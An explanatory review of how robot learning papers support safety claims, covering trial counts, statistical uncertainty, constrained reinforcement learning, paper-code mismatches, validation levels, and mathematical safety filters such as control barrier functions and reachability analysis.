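# How robot learning research supports its safety claims

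## What robot learning papers claim when they call a system safe

In robot learning, robots acquire their behaviour from data or practice, whereas older robots followed motions that an engineer had written out. The result is a policy, a program that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint positions, sometimes a spoken or written instruction) into actions. Learned policies now fold laundry and pack groceries in laboratories, and companies have built them into four-legged robots that inspect industrial sites. Because these programs move heavy hardware, a mistake can break a plate or injure a person, and researchers often describe a new method as safe, or as safer than its predecessor.

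"Safe" has no single meaning in robot learning papers. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines safety broadly, as preventing, detecting and mitigating failures that could cause physical harm, damage an object, break a stated constraint or leave the task beyond recovery. It excludes deliberate attacks, which it treats as a security problem. Individual papers usually claim something much narrower, and their claims differ enough that good evidence for one can provide no support for another.

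### One arm and a dirty table

Clearing a table is a common test task. In *FAST* (2025), a single robot arm has to put trash into a trash can and dishes into a bin. The training data came from scenes with about 70 objects. For the test, the researchers laid out twelve objects in an arrangement new to the robot, with utensils on top of trash and some objects blocking others. The score was the share of objects that ended up in the right place.

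*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which the arm works. Sensors measure the arm and the table, the policy selects an action, a controller converts it into motor commands, and the next camera image gives evidence of what happened. Unlike a program that labels photographs, the robot changes what it will see next with each action, so an early mistake alters every later decision.

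Imitation learning is one of the two main ways to train the policy. People steer the arm through the task while a computer records the images and movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning in which the policy learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. Imitation is also the usual way to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start from a model that already handles pictures and text, then fine-tune it on robot recordings. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the objective as maximising $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$, averaged over the recordings, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $o$ the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the short sequence of actions that the human demonstrator took.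 This objective has no term for harm, though the policy has careful behaviour to copy if the demonstrators were careful.

Robots trained by imitation are known to struggle outside their training distribution, the range of scenes, objects and conditions in the recordings. When the arm drifts slightly off course, it can reach a scene that no demonstrator faced. It then has no example to follow, and its errors compound. The same problem arises when somebody changes the plates or the lighting, which is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of testing or use. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a robot trained only on demonstrations on a two-armed version of the task, in which one arm picks up a bowl and hands it to the other, which places it in a drying basket. The robot succeeded in 20% of its trials with 100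 demonstrations and 30% with 300.

The other route is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to get more of it. Jiang and colleagues used RL to train small specialist networks on the two most delicate steps, grasping the second bowl and handing it over, and then trained the VLA to reproduce what the specialists had learned. After 50 further runs on the robot, it cleared the table in all 30 trials. The specialists' reward was one for completing the delicate step and zero otherwise, so a grasp that scraped a neighbouring plate would have received the same reward as a clean one, as long as it held and nobody halted the run.

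Training a policy on a physical robot is slow and can break the robot, so many researchers train in simulation and transfer the result. This leaves a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the policy behaves in the simulator and on a physical robot.

To test a policy, researchers set up the table, start the policy, and let it run until it succeeds, fails or exceeds a time limit. One such run is a trial, or rollout, and the share of trials in which the robot completes the task is the success rate. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which also has a single arm clear twelve objects from a table, used ten trials per task for each policy. In the 30 trials of Jiang and colleagues, the bowls started at random positions inside a marked region, while the basket, two plates and a cup stayed where they were. A trial counted as a success if both bowls ended up stacked in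 the basket before a timeout or a safety abort. A run that somebody stopped because it looked dangerous would therefore have counted as a failure, just like a run in which the gripper missed the bowl. All 30 trials succeeded, which is strong evidence of competence but doesn't show whether the arm hit the cup.

### Four claims under one word

If a paper about the table-clearing arm has "safe" in its title, the word could mean that the arm breaks the rules less often than an earlier system did. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) makes this type of claim. Its training method lowered the accumulated safety cost by 57% relative to SafeVLA, an earlier method, averaged over five navigation and manipulation environments, and raised the task success rate by 0.13. To support the same claim for the table, the researchers would run both policies on the same dishes from the same starting positions and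 count constraint violations, which are events the designers ruled out in advance, such as a collision or too much force on a glass. They would also have to report the counts, because a percentage reduction doesn't show how many violations remain. An arm that used to knock over 100 glasses a month and now knocks over 43 has improved by 57%, but it still knocks over too many for a restaurant to use it.

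A robot that never moves violates no safety rules, so counting violations can also overstate safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robots that handle objects, measures this effect. For policies not trained on the benchmark's own data, between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never engaged with an object it was supposed to handle. The benchmark's main measure is therefore "safe success", the share of runs in which the robot completes the task and respects the safety rules. It was near zero for these policies and rose to between 7.5% and 29.8% after fine-tuning.

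A paper might instead use "safe" to describe the learning process, since a robot that learns by trial and error makes errors as it practises. *SLAC* (2025) has the robot first learn a repertoire of movements in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes of action, before any practice on the real machine. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice into a learned video model that predicts what the cameras would see and how likely a collision would be. A claim about safe learning needs a log that starts with the first practice run. Testing only the finished policy is not enough, because a policy that now clears the table perfectly may have broken many dishes while learning. The log also has to include every time a human stopped, corrected or reset the robot. Jiang and colleagues' specialists, for example, practised with people ready to take over. If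 a person catches every falling bowl, none break, so readers need to know the number of catches as well.

Some papers offer a mathematical guarantee of safety. *X-Safe* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees that a robot arm will avoid collisions in "quasi-static" environments, roughly those in which the surroundings barely move. Its method is a safety filter, a layer that runs alongside the policy and overrides actions that would lead to an unsafe state. Readers can check the derivation, but it doesn't establish whether its assumptions hold where the robot is used. They may hold well enough in a closed, empty room, but they fail at a dinner table when someone reaches across for a glass.

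The most ambitious claim is that the arm is fit for use around people, which covers far more than collisions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as keeping the robot and its environment out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as a collision or an excessive force on a person. Semantic safety means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and who is present, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

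Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* comes close to claiming that a system is fit for use when it presents the Gemini Robotics 1.5 model as acting appropriately around humans because it can think through real-world risks. In one example, the model marks the moment of danger in a video of a child near an electrical outlet. This ability is useful, but it is far from evidence that a robot arm will stop in time when a child leans over the table. To show that, the developers would have to name the operating conditions (which rooms, which tasks, which people, at what hours), list what could go wrong in them, and show for each hazard why the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this kind of structured argument and its supporting evidence a safety case. Trials, proofs and practice logs can all be part of a safety case, but none of them is enough on its own.

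### What a cost limit bounds

Much of the research under the name "safe reinforcement learning" rests on one piece of mathematics, the constrained Markov decision process. The ordinary version describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the total. For the table, the cost might be one for every time step in which the arm presses against something it should not touch. Write $R$ for the total reward of a run and $C$ for its total cost. The problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

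$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for an expected value, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, so individual runs can exceed the limit as long as the average does not. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a limit of 25. A policy has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well below the limit, although one run in ten reaches four times the limit. At the table, that would be nine evenings without incident and one on which the arm grinds a plate against the wall for a hundred time steps.

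Tetteh and Fleming also measured how bad the worst runs get in practice. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated tasks in which vehicles steer around hazards, with a cost limit of 25, and ran each trained policy 100 times. Depending on the algorithm and the task, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average across all runs. On one task, an algorithm called CPO kept its average cost to 19, but its worst tenth of runs still averaged 139. Its reward on that task was only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25. The size of the effect may well differ for a robot arm, but keeping the average under a limit still wouldn't guarantee that individual runs stay under it.

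The usual training procedure may fail to keep even the average cost within the limit. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, includes the limit in the objective by maximising $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$, and raises the weight $\lambda$ whenever the measured average cost is too high. Two policies with the same average cost get the same correction, even if they spread that cost differently over their runs. Tetteh and Fleming note that when the method is used with neural networks, it does not guarantee that the final policy meets the limit. Tayal and Nambi call this kind of enforcement "soft", and their own method replaces it with a learned estimate of which situations the robot can still get out of safely. Because that estimate can be wrong, they report the resulting safety as an empirical observation.

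One stricter formulation, set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the cost of a run to stay within the limit with probability one, which rules out the bad tenth. Another places the limit on every step. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) argues that a limit on whole runs suits quantities that add up harmlessly, such as energy consumption, while avoiding accidents calls for a limit on each step. The per-step limit seems right for the table, because handling other glasses safely does not make up for breaking one.

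Theoretical results on learning without violations also rely on averages. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) defines a violation as an expected cost above the limit, so a robot arm clearing a table could break a plate without committing a violation. The zero-violation setting assumes that the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists, the goal weakens to keeping the total violation bounded.

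### Grades of evidence and places of testing

Kim and colleagues sort the evidence behind safety claims into three grades. Formal evidence is a theorem or logical check that establishes a definite safety conclusion from explicit assumptions. Statistical evidence supports a statement about probability, such as a confidence interval for the collision rate (a range computed from test data by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repetitions). Empirical evidence is what researchers observed in simulations, benchmarks or case studies, without a formal or probabilistic guarantee. A proof holds only within its model of the world, which always leaves something out. A probability bound depends on its assumptions and data. Observations from one benchmark may not generalise, and they rarely cover the unusual cases that cause accidents.

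Kim and colleagues grade each paper by the strongest safety claim that its analysis or tests directly support, regardless of the paper's vocabulary. *X-Safe* refers to guarantees, but they are probabilistic, so its evidence is statistical by these definitions. *ShieldVLA* builds on reachability theory, a branch of control theory with proven theorems, but its safety results are empirical. The rule is generous, because a paper with a theorem about an idealised arm and a handful of trials on a real one would count as formal, even if the trials are what a buyer would care about.

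Kim and colleagues do not count task success as evidence of safety, because unsafe behaviour can persist in runs that end well. They do not count robustness, meaning steady performance under noise or changed conditions, by itself either. If a robot arm still clears the table after someone dims the lights, researchers have shown that it copes with dim light. The test becomes evidence of safety once they also record collisions, excessive force or failed recoveries. Kim and colleagues add that evidence about one layer of a robot does not transfer to another. For example, verifying a plan to pick up a glass, carry it to the bin and let go does not establish how hard the gripper will squeeze.

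Where the tests took place is a separate matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) provides a scale for this, which sorts published methods into six levels of real-world success. The right-hand column below shows what each level means for the table-clearing arm.

| Level | Where the researchers validated the method | What that could mean for the arm |
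|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only | A simulated arm and simulated dishes |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions | One table, one set of dishes |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions | Many tables, dishes and layouts in the laboratory |
| 3 | Confined real-world operation | One corner of a working canteen |
| 4 | Diverse, representative real-world operation | Many canteens, including the lunch rush |
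| 5 | Commercial products | An arm that customers can buy |

The scale measures how mature a method is, regardless of how hard the task is, and it is independent of the three grades. A theorem can accompany a Level 0 simulation, and a Level 3 trial in a canteen can run for weeks without anyone counting collisions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their placements are partly subjective. They had only the experiments that authors chose to report, and they note that many papers described a single real-world trial. Jiang and colleagues' arms, with their marked region and fixed basket, would probably be placed at Level 1 based on 30 trials, but so could an arm that had cleared one table once.

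## What counts of published papers show about testing

An arm that has cleared a table once and a pair of arms that have cleared it 30 times can have the same validation level, so readers have to look up the number of trials in each paper. A few researchers have counted trials across groups of papers. Their audits cover the evaluation of learned robots in general, rather than only papers that claim safety, and none reports how many papers recorded collisions or excessive force. The audits therefore can't show what share of safety claims rests on weak tests, and researchers who claim safety may well test more carefully than their colleagues. But the audits do show how much testing is normal in the field, which gives a fair idea of what a typical set of physical trials could support.

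### Trials per condition

The largest of these audits concerns robot hands with several fingers, which researchers train to grasp tools, pass objects from hand to hand or turn a cube in the palm. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) examined 113 papers on training or testing such hands. Of these, 89 report an experiment on a physical robot. Nineteen of those, about one in five, never state how many trials the researchers ran, which a reader needs to know to judge the success rate.

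The other 70 papers give a number of trials. Of these, 39 give the number per condition, for example one method on one task; 24 give only a total for the whole experiment, ranging from 12 to 750; and seven are unclear. Among the 39, the most common number was ten and the median was 15, although the median is nearer 20 for each year since 2024 in Abuelsamen's text. The experiments have not grown, but reporting has improved slightly. About two-thirds of the papers from 2025 onwards state a trial count, compared with three-fifths of earlier ones.

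These figures depend on how Abuelsamen collected and read the papers. Abuelsamen started with well-known works on six topics and searched for more until mid-September 2026. A language model helped turn the text of each paper into structured notes, under a rule that anything missing from the text be marked "not stated". The first pass found 34 physical experiments without a trial count, but a second check showed that 15 of those papers did give one. They had listed trials task by task, and the database had room for only a single number. The corrected figure of 19 could still be too high, because the second check covered the notes and not every original paper. Abuelsamen also added one highly relevant paper three weeks after the search closed, and concludes that the search probably missed others.

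A smaller survey in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tabulated 13 papers on vision-language-action models (VLAs) from 2023 to 2025 that included physical experiments. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. One team ran three trials on each of five objects, and another ran 20 trials on most tasks but only five on cooking shrimp. None of the 13 papers reported confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. Arkhangelskiy lists a fourteenth study as the exception, with 50 physical and 200 simulated trials per condition and a full statistical analysis.

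This survey is weaker evidence than it appears. Arkhangelskiy does not explain how the 13 papers were chosen, and several entries in the table are as vague as "tens per task". The table also serves to introduce a new benchmark from Arkhangelskiy's own company, which gives the author a reason to find fault with existing practice. At least six of the 13 papers are also among Abuelsamen's 113, so the two surveys are not independent. They agree where they can be compared directly, with both listing about ten trials per task for a policy called π0.

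Roboticists had complained about these reporting problems before anyone measured how common they were. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, argues that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. Abuelsamen's figures only partly support this complaint, since most papers with physical experiments do state a trial count. Missing statistics may be the more widespread problem, and not only in robotics. *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of papers across machine learning, found that 32% gave confidence intervals and 3% formally tested whether their new method beat a suitable baseline.

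### What ten or fifteen trials can establish

The uncertainty that the missing intervals would have shown is easy to calculate. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, write $\hat{p} = k/n$ for the observed rate. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs between

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right),$$

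where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials has an interval from 49% to 94%. With 12 successes in 15 trials, the observed rate is the same and the interval runs from 55% to 93%. Abuelsamen notes that with 20 trials each, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are not statistically distinguishable.

Safety claims often rest on a count of zero, as when a robot finishes its trials without a collision. The formula then gives an upper limit of $z^2/(n+z^2)$. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 28%, and 15 trials with a rate of up to 20%. The true rate may be far lower, but an experiment of the usual size can't show that, and it provides little evidence about accidents that happen once in a thousand runs.

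Gao and colleagues point out that trials on one robot may not be independent, because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. Fifteen trials in one afternoon may then carry less information than the formula assumes. The interval also applies only to the conditions tested. If every trial used the same table under the same lights, even a narrow interval would not show how well the robot works in a different kitchen.

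Comparing two policies on safety takes even more runs. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, four policies moved objects between bins while an operator who did not know which policy was running could trigger a safety stop. ACT, the policy with the fewest stops, was stopped in 2.0% of 151 runs, and the two fastest policies were each stopped in 4.2% of 165 runs. That is three stops for ACT and seven for each of the other two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even with more than a hundred runs per policy, several times the usual number, only the slowest policy stood out, with stops in 18.6% of its 118 runs.

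A result published as a single average score can be hard to reproduce. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues, 2019) repeated an earlier benchmark in which an industrial arm learns by trial and error to move its wrist to random points. The original researchers had published one average score for each configuration of the learning software. For each of two algorithms, Lynnerup and colleagues ran the five best configurations ten times each, using about 300 hours of robot time. For nine of the ten configurations, their results put the chance of matching the published score below 5%.

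Lynnerup and colleagues conclude that one run does not represent the range of results a method can produce. They do not dismiss the original work as irreproducible. Selection may have added to the gap, because these configurations were the best of 30, and the best of 30 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

Two details of the replication matter more for safety than the scores do. The researchers ran the same configuration ten times on the arm with the same random seed, which should have made the runs nearly identical. The first seven agreed, but the last three drifted away for reasons nobody established. Ten runs in the manufacturer's simulator stayed close together. One run of another configuration also failed for an unknown reason, and the researchers excluded it from the statistics as an outlier. Excluding it is defensible when the aim is to estimate typical performance, but in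 a safety study an unexplained failure would be the run most worth investigating.

### New objects and different yardsticks

Many papers claim that a robot can handle objects it did not encounter in training. The number of objects tested matters at least as much as the number of trials, because a hundred grasps of the same mug show little about whether the robot can grasp a wine glass. Abuelsamen found 40 papers that state how many unfamiliar objects the researchers tested, and half used ten or fewer. Another eight tested unfamiliar objects, but Abuelsamen's notes don't include the number. Although ten objects can be enough to reveal that a policy fails on new shapes, they are too few to show that it handles household objects safely, especially if the researchers chose ten that their gripper could hold.

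Papers also define success differently. Abuelsamen found a definition in 98 of the 113 papers, and no two were the same. One team counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. Another team, working in simulation, required a hold of half a second. A hand that drops a glass after three seconds would fail the first test and pass the second, so readers can learn almost nothing from the two success rates about which hand is more likely to break things.

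Many of the definitions are not measurements. Abuelsamen rechecked the papers that had seemed to lack a definition and found one in 19 of them. Of those 19, 11 scored runs against a rubric or gave partial credit for completed stages, five relied on someone judging by eye whether the robot had done the task, and only one gave a numerical threshold. Scoring by eye can work well within a single laboratory, but a second laboratory would struggle to repeat it. A collision count would have the same problem if the observer decided what counted as a collision.

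### Papers compared with their code

A paper can report its trials in full and still misdescribe the policy that the researchers trained. Abuelsamen checked papers against their code where possible. Of the 113 papers, 63 came with code that Abuelsamen could read, and eight of those 63 give a value that conflicts with the code.

Some of the eight differences are small. One paper gives a penalty on abrupt changes of action a weight of −0.25, while the code uses −0.2. Others could change what the robot learns. The paper on PenSpin, a method for spinning pens in a robot hand, describes random pushes on the object during training, a common way to prepare a policy for disturbances. The only released configuration file with a setting for those pushes sets their force to zero. The paper on PhysHOI, which trains simulated bodies to imitate how people handle objects, gives a weight to errors in the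 object's rotation. The released code sets that error to zero, so the weight has no effect. PhysHOI's success criterion uses only position, so the difference would not have been visible in its success rate.

Abuelsamen offers several innocent explanations for the mismatches. Researchers often tidy up their code after publication or carry it into their next project, so the public version may not be the one that produced the results. A default setting in a public file may not be the one used in the experiment. Some mismatches are typing errors. Abuelsamen wrote to the researchers behind every paper on the list before publishing. One reply led to the removal of a comparison. In another, PianoMime's first author confirmed that the code for the piano-playing system had produced the results and that the paper's description was imprecise. Most of the others had not answered by the deadline. Abuelsamen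 draws no conclusions from their silence and does not claim that any of the reported results are wrong.

The comparison also found 31 discrepancies that Abuelsamen classified differently and left out of the eight. In 14 cases the problem was the survey's own reading of the files, in eight the researchers had never released the relevant component, in five the code was a later version, and in four the paper contradicted itself. The eight that Abuelsamen counted are about 13% of the papers with readable code, and nobody can make the comparison for the 50 papers without readable code.

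The eight listed mismatches show that a printed description may not match how a policy was trained. None of them concerns a penalty for collisions, so they are not evidence that researchers overstate their safety measures. But if a paper states that its robot was trained with a penalty for pressing too hard, a reader who wanted to rely on that would need the configuration file from the actual training run.

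### From simulation to everyday use

Abuelsamen's survey also records no physical experiment for 24 of its 113 papers, about a fifth. Of the 28 papers on learned control of two hands at once, seven had no physical robot. The share of simulation-only papers could be quite different in safe reinforcement learning, which the survey did not sample.

Tang and colleagues, who devised the six validation levels, made the broadest comparison of papers that used a physical robot. They reviewed papers on robots trained with deep reinforcement learning and grouped them by type of task. The third column below counts the papers whose robots learned entirely in simulation and then worked in the physical world without further training. One paper appears under both locomotion and manipulation.

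| Kind of task | Papers | Learned only in simulation | State of real-world use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (walking, flying) | 41 | 36 | In commercial four-legged robots; two-legged robots and drones less mature |
| Navigation | 30 | 23 | Most commercial systems still relied on classical methods |
| Manipulation from a fixed base | 41 | 17 | Few deployments; some reports of use in order fulfilment |
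| Manipulation on a moving base | 19 | 15 | Early successes, mainly on short tasks |
| Working with or around people | 12 | 7 | Limited success, especially in physical collaboration |

Tang and colleagues chose papers that had achieved at least some success in the real world, so their table can't be used to estimate how much of the field stays in simulation. It also predates several of the VLAs in Arkhangelskiy's survey. The ordering is still informative because it reflects differences between the tasks themselves. Four-legged robots are cheap and stable, and their movements are comparatively easy to simulate. Two-legged robots and drones are more likely to fail catastrophically after a control error. Learned walking therefore succeeds partly because four-legged robots tolerate errors well, an advantage that doesn't carry over to a robot arm holding a knife.

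The third column matters for claims about safe learning. A robot dog that learned to walk in simulation fell over only in simulation while it was learning, so its later success in a factory is no evidence that it could have practised there safely. Tang and colleagues list safe learning in the real world as an open problem even for four-legged robots. More than half of the manipulation papers involved some learning from physical robots, and a log of accidents during practice would be most useful in those papers.

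In navigation, Tang and colleagues attribute the preference for classical methods partly to the lack of safety guarantees for learned ones. To work around this in one field test, researchers who put a learned cruise-control policy into 100 cars to smooth the flow of traffic kept its commands within thresholds set by hand. The test was much larger than a laboratory trial, but any safety record it produced reflects the policy and the thresholds together.

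Research on robots working around people has the least extensive record of real-world testing. The colour key for its 12 papers stops at confined real-world operation (Level 3), while the keys for the other four groups in the table include diverse real-world operation (Level 4). It is also the only key with an entry for simulation alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to the difficulty of getting realistic experience with people, who are expensive to involve and hard to model. Many of the researchers instead trained their robots with simulated people based on motion recordings or simple rules written by hand. Only four of the 12 papers involved a robot and a person physically working together, on tasks such as packing or handing over an object.

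## The case for mathematical guarantees

Even thousands of trials cover only a fraction of the situations a robot can get into. Researchers in control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer physical systems, argue that developers should prove a robot safe instead of inferring its safety from tests. An arm can pass through infinitely many combinations of positions and speeds, and a proof can cover all of them, including those nobody thought to test.

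Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, write that establishing safety "requires careful and principled mathematical reasoning". Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, want "categorical, rather than high-probability, avoidance of catastrophic failure states". Their formulation requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero, so a limit on average cost is not enough.

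Counting violations can also miss danger that has not yet led to one. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can make a later catastrophe unavoidable. For example, a robot that crosses a kitchen at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop. If it is heading for a glass door 40 cm away, it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

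### How a safety filter works

Control theorists usually prove properties of a safety filter between the learned policy and the motors, rather than of the policy itself. If the filter works, the robot stays safe whatever the policy outputs.

Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. At each control step, the learned policy proposes an action, and the monitor checks whether the robot could still stay safe after taking it. If so, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the intervention scheme replaces it with either the fallback policy's action or the nearest action that passes the check. The proof is by induction. A robot that starts in a safe state and only takes actions that leave a safe option open never runs out of safe options.

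The designer chooses a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that if $h$ is not falling at any point where it equals zero, a robot that starts inside the set stays inside. Engineers can therefore check this condition at each point on the edge instead of examining every path the robot might take.

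A condition that applies only at the edge would let a robot race up to the wall and then require it to stop instantly. Control barrier functions, one of the two most widely used tools for building filters, avoid this by extending the condition to the whole safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The simplest choice, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also makes, is to multiply $h$ by a positive constant, so that the right-hand side becomes $-\alpha h(x)$. The safety margin may then shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out.

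Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild technical assumptions, any smooth enough controller that satisfies this inequality keeps the robot in the safe set. They also prove that if some controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded set, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some choice of $\alpha$, so the method doesn't exclude any such set that a robot could stay within.

At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

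$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

The solution is the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. For robots whose commands enter the equations of motion linearly, finding this action is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly.

### A robot, a wall and a drift

Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at $x = 0$, and its command $u$ is its velocity, negative towards the wall. With $h = x$, the rate of change of $h$ is $u$, so the filter permits velocities down to $-\alpha x$. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s from a metre away and at 10 cm/s from ten centimetres away. If a policy always commands 30 cm/s towards the wall, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 30 cm from the wall. After that the filter slows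 the robot, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\alpha t}$ without reaching zero.

The proof assumes that the robot moves at the commanded velocity. On a slightly sloping floor, it might also drift towards the wall at 0.05 m/s. The filter still permits $u = -\alpha x$, so the true velocity is $-\alpha x - 0.05$, which is zero only at $x = -0.05$. The robot settles 5 cm past the limit or, if the wall is solid, keeps pressing against it. The derivation is correct, but its assumption about velocity is false on this floor.

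If engineers know that the drift never exceeds some bound $b$, they can repair the filter by adding the bound to the condition, which becomes $u \ge -\alpha x + b$. Even under the worst drift, the true velocity is then at least $-\alpha x$, so the original proof applies again. With a constant true drift $d$, a robot whose policy keeps pushing towards the wall settles at $x = (b - d)/\alpha$. The table gives some cases.

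| True drift (m/s) | Drift allowed for (m/s) | α (per second) | Where the robot settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | At the limit |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 5 cm past it |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 1 cm past it |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | At the limit |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 cm short of it |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 cm past it |

If there is no drift, allowing for it loses 5 cm of working space. An allowance that is too small reduces the overshoot but does not eliminate it. Raising $\alpha$ also reduces the overshoot, but it lets the robot approach faster, so the robot must brake harder. At 20 cm from the wall, a robot with $\alpha = 5$ is allowed to move at 1 m/s and must then brake at 5 m/s², which may be more than its motors can deliver. With $\alpha = 1$, the figures are 0.2 m/s and 0.2 m/s².

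The same thing happens with more complicated robots. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within a "relaxation" of the safe set, a slightly larger set that extends 5 cm past the limit in this example. Ames and colleagues point out that the filter also drives the robot back towards the safe set when noise or modelling errors push it out. Against a steady drift, however, this correction only holds the robot at the 5 cm mark. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) guarantee that the robot respects its limits and recovers into the safe set, provided that disturbances stay within a stated bound. Somebody still has to supply that bound, and it could be wrong if, for example, the floor is wet.

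### Computing the safe set

For a robot with momentum, distance to the wall is not a valid choice of $h$, as the kitchen robot shows: it still has 40 cm of margin and no way to stop in time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, the other widely used tool, computes the safe set instead of relying on the designer to guess it. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearest failure state, counted as negative inside the failure region. The safety value of a state is

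$$V(x) = \sup_{\mathbf{u}}\ \min_{\tau \ge 0}\ l(\mathbf{x}(\tau)).$$

For each sequence of commands $\mathbf{u}$, the minimum is the closest the robot comes to failure. The supremum selects the best sequence. Even with full braking, the kitchen robot goes 10 cm too far, so $V$ is −0.1 m. The states where $V$ is at least zero form the largest possible safe set, because the robot can't avoid failure from any other state.

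A filter built on $V$ leaves the policy's actions unchanged inside this set and takes over at the edge. Wang and colleagues note that this switching restricts the policy least, but can make the robot jerk back and forth if the policy keeps driving it to the edge. Barrier functions correct the motion earlier and more smoothly.

Computation limits the exact method, which according to Oh and colleagues does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint. For such systems, Wang and colleagues recommend learned methods, typically neural networks that approximate $V$ or a barrier function. They define a safety certificate as a function whose properties establish safety if they hold, but training a network to have those properties doesn't show that it has them in every state.

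### Guarantees for rooms the robot has not seen

Statistical methods offer weaker guarantees but need no model of the surroundings. One of them, PAC-Bayes control (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), treats each whole environment as one sample. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) applied it to a robot that navigates furnished rooms by camera. They first trained the robot in simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture, which produced a distribution $P_0$ of policies that take different routes around obstacles. The robot draws one of these policies for each run. The team then fine-tuned $P_0$ in $N$ further rooms, chosen to resemble the places where the robot would work, to obtain a new distribution $P$.

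Each run receives a score between 0 and 1, and a run with any collision scores 0. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of the $N$ rooms,

$$R_D(P) \ \ge\ R_{\mathcal M}(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Here $R_{\mathcal M}$ is the average score in the $N$ rooms, $R_D$ is the expected score in new rooms, and the KL term measures how much fine-tuning changed the policies. The deduction grows with that change because a robot that has adapted closely to particular rooms may have learned details specific to them.

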